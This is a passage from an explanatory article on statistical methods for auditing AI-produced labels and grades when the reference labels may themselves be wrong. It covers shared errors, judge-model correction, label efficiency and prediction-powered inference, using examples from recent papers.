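# Auditing AI-produced labels and grades without an independent ground truth

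## What a sample audit can show when the reference may be wrong

An audit of AI-produced labels estimates how often an AI system labels things wrongly. The labels might be product categories in a shop's catalogue or verdicts on whether exam answers are right. There may be thousands or millions of labels, too many to check individually, so an auditor checks a sample and generalizes to the rest.

The labeller is the AI system under audit. Every item has a true label, meaning the correct answer for it, even if nobody knows what that is. The auditor wants to know the labeller's error rate, which is the share of items where its label differs from the true one. But the auditor can only get a second label for each item in the sample, from a person, another model or the same model run again. The source of these second labels is the reference. The auditor can then measure the disagreement rate, which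 is the share of items on which the labeller and the reference differ.

A sample audit measures how often the AI's labels disagree with the reference. That disagreement rate is the AI's error rate in the sample if the reference is always right, and ordinary statistical methods can then estimate the error rate across all the labels. When the reference is sometimes wrong, the two rates can differ, and estimating the error rate from the disagreement rate requires assumptions that mostly can't be tested with the comparison alone.

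People use AI systems as references anyway, largely because of cost and scale. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues collected 413,562 usable verdicts from language models on answers to a single multiple-choice exam. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 6,900 hours. Some labels also require reviewers with rare skills. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark's task materials in which human reviewers had to cite source code or commits to support their verdicts. Language models labelled the tasks in two rounds and agreed on 1,400 of them, and people then reviewed 90 of those.

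### Sampling error

Suppose first that all the auditor wants is the disagreement rate $d$ over the whole set of labels. The auditor draws $n$ items at random, gets a reference label for each, and counts $X$ disagreements. As long as the sample is a small part of the set, $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}d^k(1-d)^{n-k}.$$

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of $d$ that fit the observed count reasonably well. The exact version includes a value of $d$ if, at that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. With 20 disagreements in 1,000 items, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The 95% refers to the procedure. If an auditor repeated the whole audit many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the real $d$.

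Audits often find no disagreements in the sample, but this does not mean that the disagreement rate $d$ is zero. The chance of seeing none in $n$ items is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $d$ gives an upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$. So no disagreements in 300 items means that $d$ is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. The limit is looser for small samples, and is about 7% for 40 items with no disagreements.

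Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder guarantee that needs less. For any quantity between 0 and 1, including partial-credit grades that are not simple matches or mismatches, the sample average $\hat d$ satisfies

$$\Pr(|\hat d-d|\ge\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

As Choi and colleagues note, this also holds when the auditor samples without replacement, so that no item comes up twice. The auditor can use it to choose a sample size before seeing any data. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 items, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400. But with 1,000 items the margin is 4.3 points regardless of how many disagreements the auditor finds, which is too wide to tell a 2% rate from a 4% one. After 300 items with no disagreement, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 7% on $d$, while the binomial gives 1%.

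Both methods depend on random sampling more than their formulas make obvious. Suppose an auditor with a perfect reference checks 1,000 of a million labels and finds 980 correct. If those 1,000 weren't drawn at random, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.098% to 99.998%, because the other 999,000 labels could be all wrong or all right. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds and keep them separate from confidence intervals. They also simulated 5,000 audits at each of several sample sizes, using answers whose correctness they already knew. With 200 labels, sampled in proportion to the number of answers at each of the model's confidence levels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points. Large errors were rarer than Hoeffding's inequality allows, so the sampling theory works when the reference is correct.

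An auditor can still invalidate the guarantee by checking the count as it comes in and stopping when it looks good. For this situation, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often the auditor looks.

Real audits usually don't rely on a single random draw. In the CyberGym audit, reviewers oversampled the categories where they expected problems. They changed 2 of 90 labels (2.2%), but both came from a group of 149 tasks of which they had sampled 25. Weighting by group size lowers the estimate to 0.85% of the 1,400 tasks, or about 12 wrong labels. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, since groups with no observed errors may still contain some. This caution is right, because one of those groups is the set of 40 items with no observed errors discussed above.

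*SynthAVE* (2026) has a larger example, from online shopping. One expert reviewed 400 product labels on which a labelling pipeline agreed with the majority of a panel of language models, and overturned 12. The paper reports this as 3.0%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.7%. That interval is symmetric, which suits small percentages poorly; the exact binomial method gives about 1.6% to 5.2%. The expert was unsure about 6 more labels, and counting those as wrong would raise the rate to 4.5%. All of these intervals account for sampling error but not for the expert's own mistakes.

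### When the reference errs too

Human references make mistakes, or at least contradict each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from several cultures, human annotators agreed fairly well on scores but much less on which of 13 types of error an answer contained. Models used as references make mistakes too. Suppose the labeller is wrong on a share $e$ of the items, the reference is wrong on a share $r$, and both are wrong on a share $c$, the shared errors.

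With only two possible labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", the bookkeeping is short. The labeller alone is wrong on $e-c$ of the items, and there the two disagree. The reference alone is wrong on $r-c$, and they disagree there as well. Where both are wrong they have both picked the one remaining label, so they agree. Adding up the disagreements gives

$$d=e+r-2c.$$

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, derives the same relation in terms of agreement. Only one of the relation's four quantities can be observed without true labels.

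Rearranging gives the gap between the real error rate and the disagreement rate, $e-d=2c-r$. The disagreement rate equals the labeller's real error rate if the labeller shares exactly half of the reference's errors, overstates it if the labeller shares fewer than half, and understates it if the labeller shares more than half. The last case can arise in practice. The two language-model judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

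In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider a "check model" that flags an item as wrong whenever it disagrees with the model under test. For this to work, the check model must agree where the tested model is right and disagree where it is wrong. The first condition is usually not hard to meet, because both models were trained on the same data. But the shared training data can also lead both models to make similar mistakes, and then the accuracy estimate is too high.

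Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because a new diagnostic test usually has to be compared with an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalyzes data on a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The original study's final results reported that the test missed 15.4% of infections, but it counted people as infected if they tested positive on PCR, a laboratory test that itself misses some infections. Based on earlier research, Obradović assumes that PCR misses 10% of infected people and never gives a false positive. PCR then catches 90% of infections, and the antigen test misses 15.4% of those, or 13.9% of all infected people. If the antigen test also misses everyone PCR missed, the total is 23.9%. Any infected people it caught that PCR missed would have a positive antigen result and a negative PCR result,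 and too few people had that combination to bring the total below 20%. Under these assumptions, the true miss rate is therefore between 20% and 23.9%, higher than the published 15.4%.

### How far the true error rate can be from the disagreement rate

Tasks with more than two labels break the exact identity, because two graders can both be wrong and still disagree. A useful inequality survives. Take any item that the labeller gets wrong. Either the reference is right about it, in which case the two disagree, or the reference is wrong about it too. Every labeller error therefore falls among the disagreements or among the reference's errors, and so

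$$e\le d+r.$$

The same reasoning with the roles swapped gives a lower limit of $|d - r|$ for $e$. Both limits hold however the errors relate to each other, and they differ by at most twice the smaller of $d$ and $r$.

If the labeller agrees with the reference on every item, the two have the same error rate. For example, if the reference is wrong on exactly 5% of the items, the labeller is also wrong on exactly 5%, because it gives the same wrong answers.

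If the auditor can't put a limit on $r$, they can't conclude anything about accuracy from perfect agreement. Two graders that are wrong on the same items never disagree, whether those items make up 1% of the total or 40%. Setting $e=r=c$ in the identity gives $d=0$ for any error rate. In statistical terms, $e$ is not identifiable from $d$, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Platanios and colleagues point out a related symmetry for two-way labels. If every grader's error rate changes from $e$ to $1-e$, the agreement rates stay the same, so even with a whole group of classifiers, the auditor needs some outside assurance that its members do better than chance.

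Two graders can agree often and still both be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reports that pairs of language-model judges gave the same label 95.4% to 95.9% of the time, but notes that "agreement among LLM judges shows reliability, not validity". Human labels, the planned check of validity, were still pending. Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. It still compares the graders with each other rather than with the true labels, so shared errors raise it just as correct answers do.

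### An example with 20 disagreements

The earlier sample of 1,000 items had 20 disagreements, or 2%. If we ignore sampling error for now, the disagreement rate in the full set is also 2%. If the labels are binary and the reference has a known error rate of 5%, the limits put the labeller's error rate between 3% and 7%. The table shows how the errors could be distributed in each 1,000 items.

| Case | Both wrong | Only labeller wrong | Only reference wrong | Disagreements | Labeller's error rate |
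|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest possible | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3% |
| In between | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5% |
| Highest possible | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 7% |

The auditor sees the same 20 disagreements in every row. A reader who treated the disagreement rate as the error rate would report 2%, which is outside the range.

In every row, too, at least 30 of the reference's 50 errors are shared. That rules out the convenient assumption that the two graders err independently, at least in its simplest form. If the errors had nothing to do with each other across the whole set, the shared errors would be $c=er$, and the identity would become

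$$d=r+e(1-2r)=5\%+0.9e.$$

Even a flawless labeller would then disagree with this reference on 5% of the items, since it would be right wherever the reference was wrong. A labeller with errors of its own would disagree more. The auditor should therefore expect at least 50 disagreements in a sample of 1,000, and the chance of getting 20 or fewer is below one in a million. Since chance is not a plausible explanation, a disagreement rate this low is evidence that the labeller and the reference share errors, even though it looks like a good result.

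Statisticians who work on this problem usually call two graders' errors independent if, among items with the same true label, knowing where one grader went wrong doesn't help to predict where the other did. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), for instance, defines the correlation between two classifiers separately for each true label. The argument can fail under this weaker kind of independence. Suppose 5% of the items are fraudulent transactions and both graders call everything legitimate. Each has an error rate of 5%, and they never disagree. Yet their errors are independent in the weaker sense, because both are always wrong on fraud and always right on the rest, so the true label alone is enough to predict each grader's errors.

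The argument holds if the reference is right on at least half of the items with each true label. The formula above, applied within each class, then gives a disagreement rate at least as high as the reference's error rate in that class, so the same is true overall. Most references worth paying for probably meet this condition, but an auditor of a rare category should check it before concluding anything from a low $d$.

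Assuming that classifiers err independently is a strong assumption, even when they were designed to do so. The builders of NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages, put considerable effort into making its classifiers' errors independent, partly by giving the classifiers different features to read. For each pair of classifiers, Platanios and colleagues compared the rate at which both erred with the product of their separate error rates. If the errors were independent in this sense, the average relative gap would be 0, but they measured about 8.2.

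### What more items would settle

The range from 3% to 7% assumes that $d$ is exactly 2%. The sample only puts $d$ between 1.2% and 3.1%, and using both ends in the limits widens the range for the labeller's error rate to about 1.9% to 8.1%. Checking more items narrows the range. With 10,000 items and 200 disagreements, it would be about 2.7% to 7.3%, and with a million items and the same rate of disagreement, it would be practically 3% to 7%. Further comparisons with the same reference would not narrow it beyond that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing which of the reference's errors the labeller shares.

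Even a low error rate in the reference can add more uncertainty than sampling does. If, for illustration, the expert in *SynthAVE* was wrong on 3% of the shopping labels, a disagreement rate of 3.0% would fit any label error rate from 0 to 6%. That range is wider than the published interval, and even a sample of 40,000 would not narrow it.

The example also depends on the 5% figure, which may be its weakest point. Someone must have measured that figure against trusted labels, which an audit accepts as true because qualified people or an exact test produced them. The figure must also hold for the items under audit. A reference that erred on 5% of a hard test set may err on only 1% of routine material, in which case 20 disagreements in 1,000 are no sign of shared errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one AI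 agent to another, because they can depend on the record of actions that the judge reads.

If the reference's error rates are reliably known, and its errors are independent of the AI's, an auditor can correct for the reference's mistakes and get a single estimate instead of a range. Otherwise, the auditor has little basis for a correction. Choi and colleagues argue that when the reliability of human graders is unknown, one label per output does not in general determine a model's accuracy, and the auditor needs repeated labels, adjudication or some further assumption.

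## A judge model with measured error rates, tested on MMLU-Pro

An audit method is best tested on labels whose errors are already known. Choi and colleagues ran their simulated audits on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models with an answer key. Each model answered up to 8,000 questions and rated how likely each answer was to be right, using a whole number from 1 to 100. Each simulated audit revealed the true label for a limited number of answers. The researchers also ran the same tests on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, an exam whose questions include images.

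An auditor can use human labels to check the labeller's answers directly, or to measure how often a second model, the judge, makes mistakes. In the second method, the judge grades every answer and the auditor corrects the total for the judge's mistakes.

### Checking answers directly

In the direct audit, the auditor sorts the answers into groups, or strata, by the labeller's stated confidence and checks a random sample from each. If stratum $j$ holds a share $\pi_j$ of all answers and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy in its sample, the estimate of overall accuracy is

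$$\hat\theta=\sum_j \pi_j\hat\theta_j.$$

Suppose the labeller is confident about 90% of its answers, and is right on 85% of those and 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80.5%. An auditor who checks 100 answers from each stratum and takes a plain average will get about 62.5%, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the answers. Weighting each stratum by its share of the answers, $\pi_j$, brings the estimate back to 80.5%.

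This works even if the stated confidence is poorly calibrated, because the auditor uses it only to sort the answers into strata. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. On MMMU-Pro all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. Random sampling within each stratum still makes $\hat\theta_j$ unbiased, however the answers were sorted. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, sorting by it wouldn't help, but it wouldn't bias the estimate either. The auditor still has to sample every stratum, because checking only the low-confidence answers would miss the confident mistakes.

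Precision depends heavily on how the auditor divides the labels among the strata. The typical error of about 2.5 points with 200 labels, mentioned earlier (2.46 exactly), came from giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size. When all strata got the same number, the error was 4.56 points, because equal allocation puts many labels in small strata that hardly affect the total. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so by the binomial formula, 200 labels without strata would give an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional allocation therefore reduced the error about as much as adding 50 labels would have, while equal allocation was no better than a plain random sample of about 75.

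Neyman allocation also assigns more labels to strata where right and wrong answers are more evenly mixed. It reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41 points, and it requires knowing each stratum's accuracy in advance, which in practice an auditor would have to estimate from a pilot sample.

These audits fix the number of checks beforehand. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, present a method called ATLAS that lets the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Before each check, a statistical model uses the corrections so far to predict the error rate in each stratum. ATLAS then picks a stratum at random, favouring large ones with uncertain labels, and an expert checks a random item from it. For the overall error rate, each check produces the number

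$$Z=\hat e+\frac{M_g}{N p_g}\,(D-\hat e_g).$$

Here $\hat e$ is the predicted error rate for the whole set of $N$ labels, $\hat e_g$ is the prediction for the chosen stratum, $M_g$ is the number of unchecked items there, $p_g$ is the probability of choosing that stratum, and $D$ is 1 if the expert finds an error and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the prediction, and dividing by $p_g$ makes up for the uneven sampling. As a result, $Z$ equals the true error rate on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

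ATLAS builds its confidence sequence by placing two imaginary bets against each candidate error rate, one that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower. If the candidate is the true rate, both bets are fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 times its starting stake. The auditor discards a candidate once either bet has grown that much. The remaining candidates form the interval, which contains the true rate throughout the audit with at least 95% probability.

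On 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, ATLAS typically needed 603 expert checks to reach a margin of 2 points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier sequential method needed 4,021, and a fixed-size audit based on Serfling's inequality, which tightens Hoeffding's for sampling without replacement, needed 4,154. ATLAS with uniform random sampling needed 814, so most of the saving came from how it builds the interval rather than how it chooses items. The advantage varies with the data. On a set of image labels, ATLAS needed 1,394 checks, while a normal-approximation interval with a fixed sample size and a known variance needed 748. Lin and colleagues treat the expert's label as true throughout, so their guarantee covers sampling error but not the expert's mistakes.

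### Correcting the judge's verdicts

In the judge-assisted audit, a second language model accepts or rejects each answer. Let $\theta$ be the labeller's accuracy, so that its error rate $e$ is $1-\theta$. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers, which is its sensitivity, and a share $a$ of the incorrect ones, which is its false-positive rate. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up $s\theta$ of the total, and incorrect answers that it accepts make up $a(1-\theta)$. Its overall acceptance rate is therefore

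$$q=s\theta+a(1-\theta).$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives $q-a=(s-a)\theta$, and so

$$\theta=\frac{q-a}{s-a}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It works only if $s$ and $a$ differ, because the verdicts of a judge that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones can't be used to estimate accuracy.

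If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 84% of a labeller's answers, then the labeller's accuracy is $(0.84-0.40)/(0.95-0.40)$, or 80%, which is 4 points lower than the raw acceptance rate.

This calculation doesn't require independent errors if the auditor measures $a$ on the labeller's own wrong answers, because each wrong answer that the judge accepts is an error they share. In the example, the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers, which are 20% of the total, so shared errors make up 8% of all answers. The judge also rejects 5% of the correct answers, or 4% of the total, which brings its error rate to 12%. The identity $d=e+r-2c$ then gives a disagreement rate of $20+12-16=16\%$, which equals the share of answers that the judge rejects.

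But if the auditor measured the 40% on some other model's wrong answers, and the judge accepts 50% of this labeller's wrong answers, then the acceptance rate of 84% corresponds to an accuracy of $0.34/0.45$, or 75.6%. The auditor cannot distinguish this case from the first one using the judge's verdicts alone.

### Why more verdicts don't remove the uncertainty

In practice the auditor has to estimate $s$ and $a$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both trusted labels and judge verdicts. (This kind of calibration concerns the judge's error rates, and has nothing to do with the labeller's confidence.) With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect answers in the calibration set and $M$ verdicts on the answers under audit, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

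$$\frac{V_q+\theta^2V_s+(1-\theta)^2V_a}{(s-a)^2}.$$

Here $V_q=q(1-q)/M$, $V_s=s(1-s)/n_1$ and $V_a=a(1-a)/n_0$ are the sampling variances of the three estimated rates. The formula treats the calibration set and the audited answers as independent samples, an assumption *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also makes to derive the estimate's large-sample distribution.

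More verdicts shrink only $V_q$. Suppose the auditor in the example has 8,000 verdicts and 200 human labels, covering 160 correct and 40 incorrect answers. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is 3.84 points, and unlimited verdicts would reduce it only to 3.77. The verdicts determine $q$ very precisely, but the auditor needs $s$ and $a$ to convert $q$ into an accuracy, and only the human labels provide those. With 40 incorrect answers, the standard error of $a$ alone is nearly 8 points. Dividing by $s-a$, which is 0.55 here, then nearly doubles every error in the numerator.

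Using the judge made the auditor's estimate worse. Counting the correct answers in a random sample of 200, without the judge, would have given a standard error of 2.83 points.

### How often a judge saves human labels

Choi and colleagues define label efficiency as the number of human labels that a direct random audit needs, divided by the number that a judge-assisted audit needs for the same precision. With unlimited verdicts and the best possible split of the calibration labels, it is

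$$\eta=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}.$$

The judge saves labels if $\eta$ is above 1. In the example above it is 0.65.

Eight models judged each other's answers, which made 56 pairs of labeller and judge on each exam. Label efficiency was above 1 for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.5, for instance, accepted 84.4% of the correct answers on MMMU-Pro but also 40.2% of the incorrect ones.

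An accurate judge can still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers, but the label efficiency was only 0.25, so an audit with this judge would need four times as many human labels as one without it. GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 80.5% accurate while providing no information. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 89% accuracy. That is only 5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, but the label efficiency was 1.45, which saves about 31% of the human labels.

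Judge verdicts also cost money, so for each of the six favourable pairs the researchers calculated the price per human label above which using the judge is cheaper overall. These break-even prices were roughly 9, 34, 75 and 80 cents for four pairs, and $4.33 and $21.55 for the other two. At $1 per human label, using the judge would save money for four of the 56 pairs. It would not save money at any price for the 50 unfavourable pairs, because the judge increases the number of human labels needed.

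Even these results probably overstate how much the judges help. The efficiency figures assume unlimited verdicts and the best split of calibration labels between correct and incorrect answers, which depends on the rates the auditor is trying to measure. In the example, the best split of 200 labels is 128 correct answers and 72 incorrect ones. But an auditor doesn't know which answers are incorrect before someone checks them, and at 80% accuracy it takes about 360 checks to find 72. Choi and colleagues don't count the extra checks, and they compute $s$ and $a$ from all the judged answers instead of from a separate calibration sample. Their baseline is also a direct audit without strata, although their own simulations show that proportional strata do better.

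The analysis also assumes that the human labels are correct. If people make mistakes, the measured $s$ and $a$ describe the judge's agreement with people, not with the truth. An auditor who knows the human error rates can correct for them, but only by assuming that the human's and the judge's errors are independent among items with the same true label. Careful calibration avoided this assumption for the labeller and the judge, but the correction requires it for the judge and the human. If people and the judge accept the same wrong answers, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

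### Intervals and pass marks

A corrected accuracy should come with an interval that reflects the uncertainty from both samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the variance formula above. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind $s$ and $a$, makes a similar adjustment to $q$, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. These changes make the interval more reliable when the calibration set is small.

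The method was tested in simulations with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, using 200 calibration labels and 1,000 verdicts. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw acceptance rate, which ignores the judge's errors, almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy levels where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out.

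They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. They treated the votes as the truth and estimated how often each of six models wins. The intervals contained the real win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals this wide can still expose an overconfident claim, but they can't separate models of similar quality.

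Lee and colleagues also compared judge-assisted audits with purely human ones, and their results are consistent with the MMLU-Pro experiment. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat direct human evaluation with the same number of human labels, though one judge was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Their condition for beating human evaluation is demanding even if the judge's verdicts are free. Suppose a judge is equally good at recognizing correct and incorrect answers. When the labeller is right half the time, the judge must be right on more than 85% of both kinds of answer. This threshold rises to 89% when the labeller is right 80% of the time, and to nearly 96% when the labeller is right 95% of the time.

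Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptably low. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this question as a hypothesis test. The auditor chooses a maximum error rate and passes the labeller only if the data would be unlikely if the true rate were that high or higher.

Suppose the maximum allowed error rate is 25%, and the judge from the example rejects 5% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. It would reject $0.75\times5\%+0.25\times60\%$, or 18.75%, of the answers from a labeller at that limit. It rejected 16% of the audited labeller's answers. If the auditor knew the judge's rates exactly and had 8,000 verdicts, a labeller would pass at the 5% significance level with a rejection rate below about 18.0%, so this one would pass. With the judge's rates estimated from 160 correct and 40 incorrect answers, the threshold drops to about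 14.9%, and the same labeller fails. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating the judge's rates the "oracle gap", and prove that it always exists when the number of verdicts is large.

They somewhat generously describe their control of false passes as a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem limits the chance of passing a bad labeller to the chosen level, such as 5%, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. With only 40 incorrect answers in the calibration set, the remainder could matter. The false-pass rate stayed under control in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe model responses. They warn that the approximation may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and that an auditor who picks the best of several judges must do so on separate data.

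### Whether the judge's error rates carry over

The interval and the test both assume that the judge has the same $s$ and $a$ on the audited answers as on the calibration set. The labeller's accuracy may differ between the two sets.

This tolerance follows from the definitions. Sensitivity is a rate among correct answers and the false-positive rate is a rate among incorrect ones, so neither depends on the proportion of correct answers. An auditor can fill half the calibration set with wrong answers to measure $a$ well, then apply the result to a labeller that is right 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where accuracy on the calibration set ran from 25% to 75% while accuracy on the audited items stayed at 50%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found the same with real judge verdicts. When the calibration set had a different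 share of correct answers from the audited items, the Rogan-Gladen correction was off by less than 0.7 points on average, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

These tests changed only the mix of correct and incorrect answers. In real audits, a change in accuracy may have a cause that also affects the judge. For example, if a labeller gets more questions wrong because the questions are harder, its mistakes may also be harder to spot.

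If the judge's real rates on the audited answers are $s'$ and $a'$, but the auditor uses $s$ and $a$, the corrected accuracy will be wrong by

$$\frac{\theta(s'-s)+(1-\theta)(a'-a)}{s-a}.$$

In the earlier example, with $a=0.40$ and $a'=0.50$, this error is the 4.4-point difference between 80% and 75.6%. A larger calibration set of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong number without reducing the error. Weak judges are especially risky because the correction divides by $s-a$. If $s-a$ is only 0.1, the correction multiplies any mismatch in the rates by ten.

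Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates carry over from one labeller to another. Two judges graded MMLU-Pro answers from two labellers, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler estimated the difference in accuracy between the labellers, first from the raw verdicts and then with the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same pair of error rates for both labellers. In the table, a positive difference means Gemma 3 was more accurate.

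| Subject and judge | $s-a$ for Gemma 3 | $s-a$ for Qwen 2.5 | True difference (points) | Raw estimate | Corrected with shared rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

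In all four rows, the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the raw one. In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, and the shared correction turned a lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 22 or 33 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so an auditor would have been confident about the wrong winner. Measuring separate error rates for each labeller removed this false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference, which combines verdicts with trusted labels for each labeller, at least identified the right winner in biology.

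The math results are more worrying in one respect, because there was little warning of the error. The judges' values of $s-a$ for the two labellers were so close that the difference could be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 clearly behind when the two were practically level. A test that finds no difference in the judge's rates therefore doesn't show that sharing them is safe.

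A judge's error rates can also change with the subject matter. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. It was wrong 2.3% of the time on MovieLens, a film catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. Measuring the error rates separately for each catalogue can help, but the MovieLens calibration set had only 3 items that were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for MovieLens came out below zero. The judge may also have seemed more accurate than it was, because the labelling form showed its verdict to the human labellers.

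When the judge's error rates depend on something the auditor can record, such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers and correcting each group before averaging. Each group then needs its own trusted labels, and the method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

The safest calibration set is a random sample of the answers under audit, because the judge's error rates on the sample then differ from its rates on all those answers only by sampling error. But the auditor then needs new human labels for every labeller, and can use those labels to estimate accuracy directly. Reusing old error rates would save many more labels, but checking that the rates still apply requires many labels too. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge accepts 50% of one labeller's wrong answers and 40% of another's, an auditor needs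 about 385 wrong answers from each. For a labeller that is right three-quarters of the time, finding that many takes about 1,550 human labels, which would be enough to estimate the labeller's accuracy directly to within about 2 points.

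## Grading a model that may be better than its judge

When a company releases a new model, the available judges are usually older models, and the new one may be better at the task than any of them. An older judge will then reject some correct answers because it would have got those questions wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how many human labels such a judge can save.

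A weaker judge's raw verdicts can rank models backwards. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. The judge is right on 80% of the questions. Model A is right on those and another 5%, and model B is right on those and another 10%. Each model disagrees with the judge only on the extra questions it gets right, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%, although B is better. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but the ranking still changed a lot when Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions.

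A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. If its verdicts are right on a share $r$ of the answers, a model's raw score can be off by up to $1-r$ in either direction, and the error can differ between models. The order of two models is guaranteed to be right only if their raw scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. Top models often differ by only a percentage point or two, so guaranteeing their order would require a judge that is right on more than 99% of each model's answers.

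### Prediction-powered inference

The auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the judge's bias separately for each model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, usually called PPI. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the judge accepts answer $i$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the answer is really correct and 0 if not. The auditor first averages the judge's grades over a large number $N$ of answers. Then people label a random sample of $n$ answers, and the auditor adds the average difference between the true label and the judge's grade:

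$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-F_j).$$

In the last section's example, the judge accepted 84% of 8,000 answers. Suppose it accepts 168 of the 200 answers in the labelled sample, and 160 of those 200 are correct. The average difference is then −4 points, so the estimate is 80%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The first average has expected value $E[F]$ and the second has expected value $E[Y]-E[F]$, so $E[F]$ cancels and leaves $E[Y]$, the true accuracy. Errors shared by the judge and the labeller don't bias the estimate, because the human labels in the sample reveal them. PPI requires a random sample of the answers under audit and correct human labels for that sample.

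A bad judge costs precision instead. If the labelled answers are separate from the other $N$, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-F)}{n}.$$

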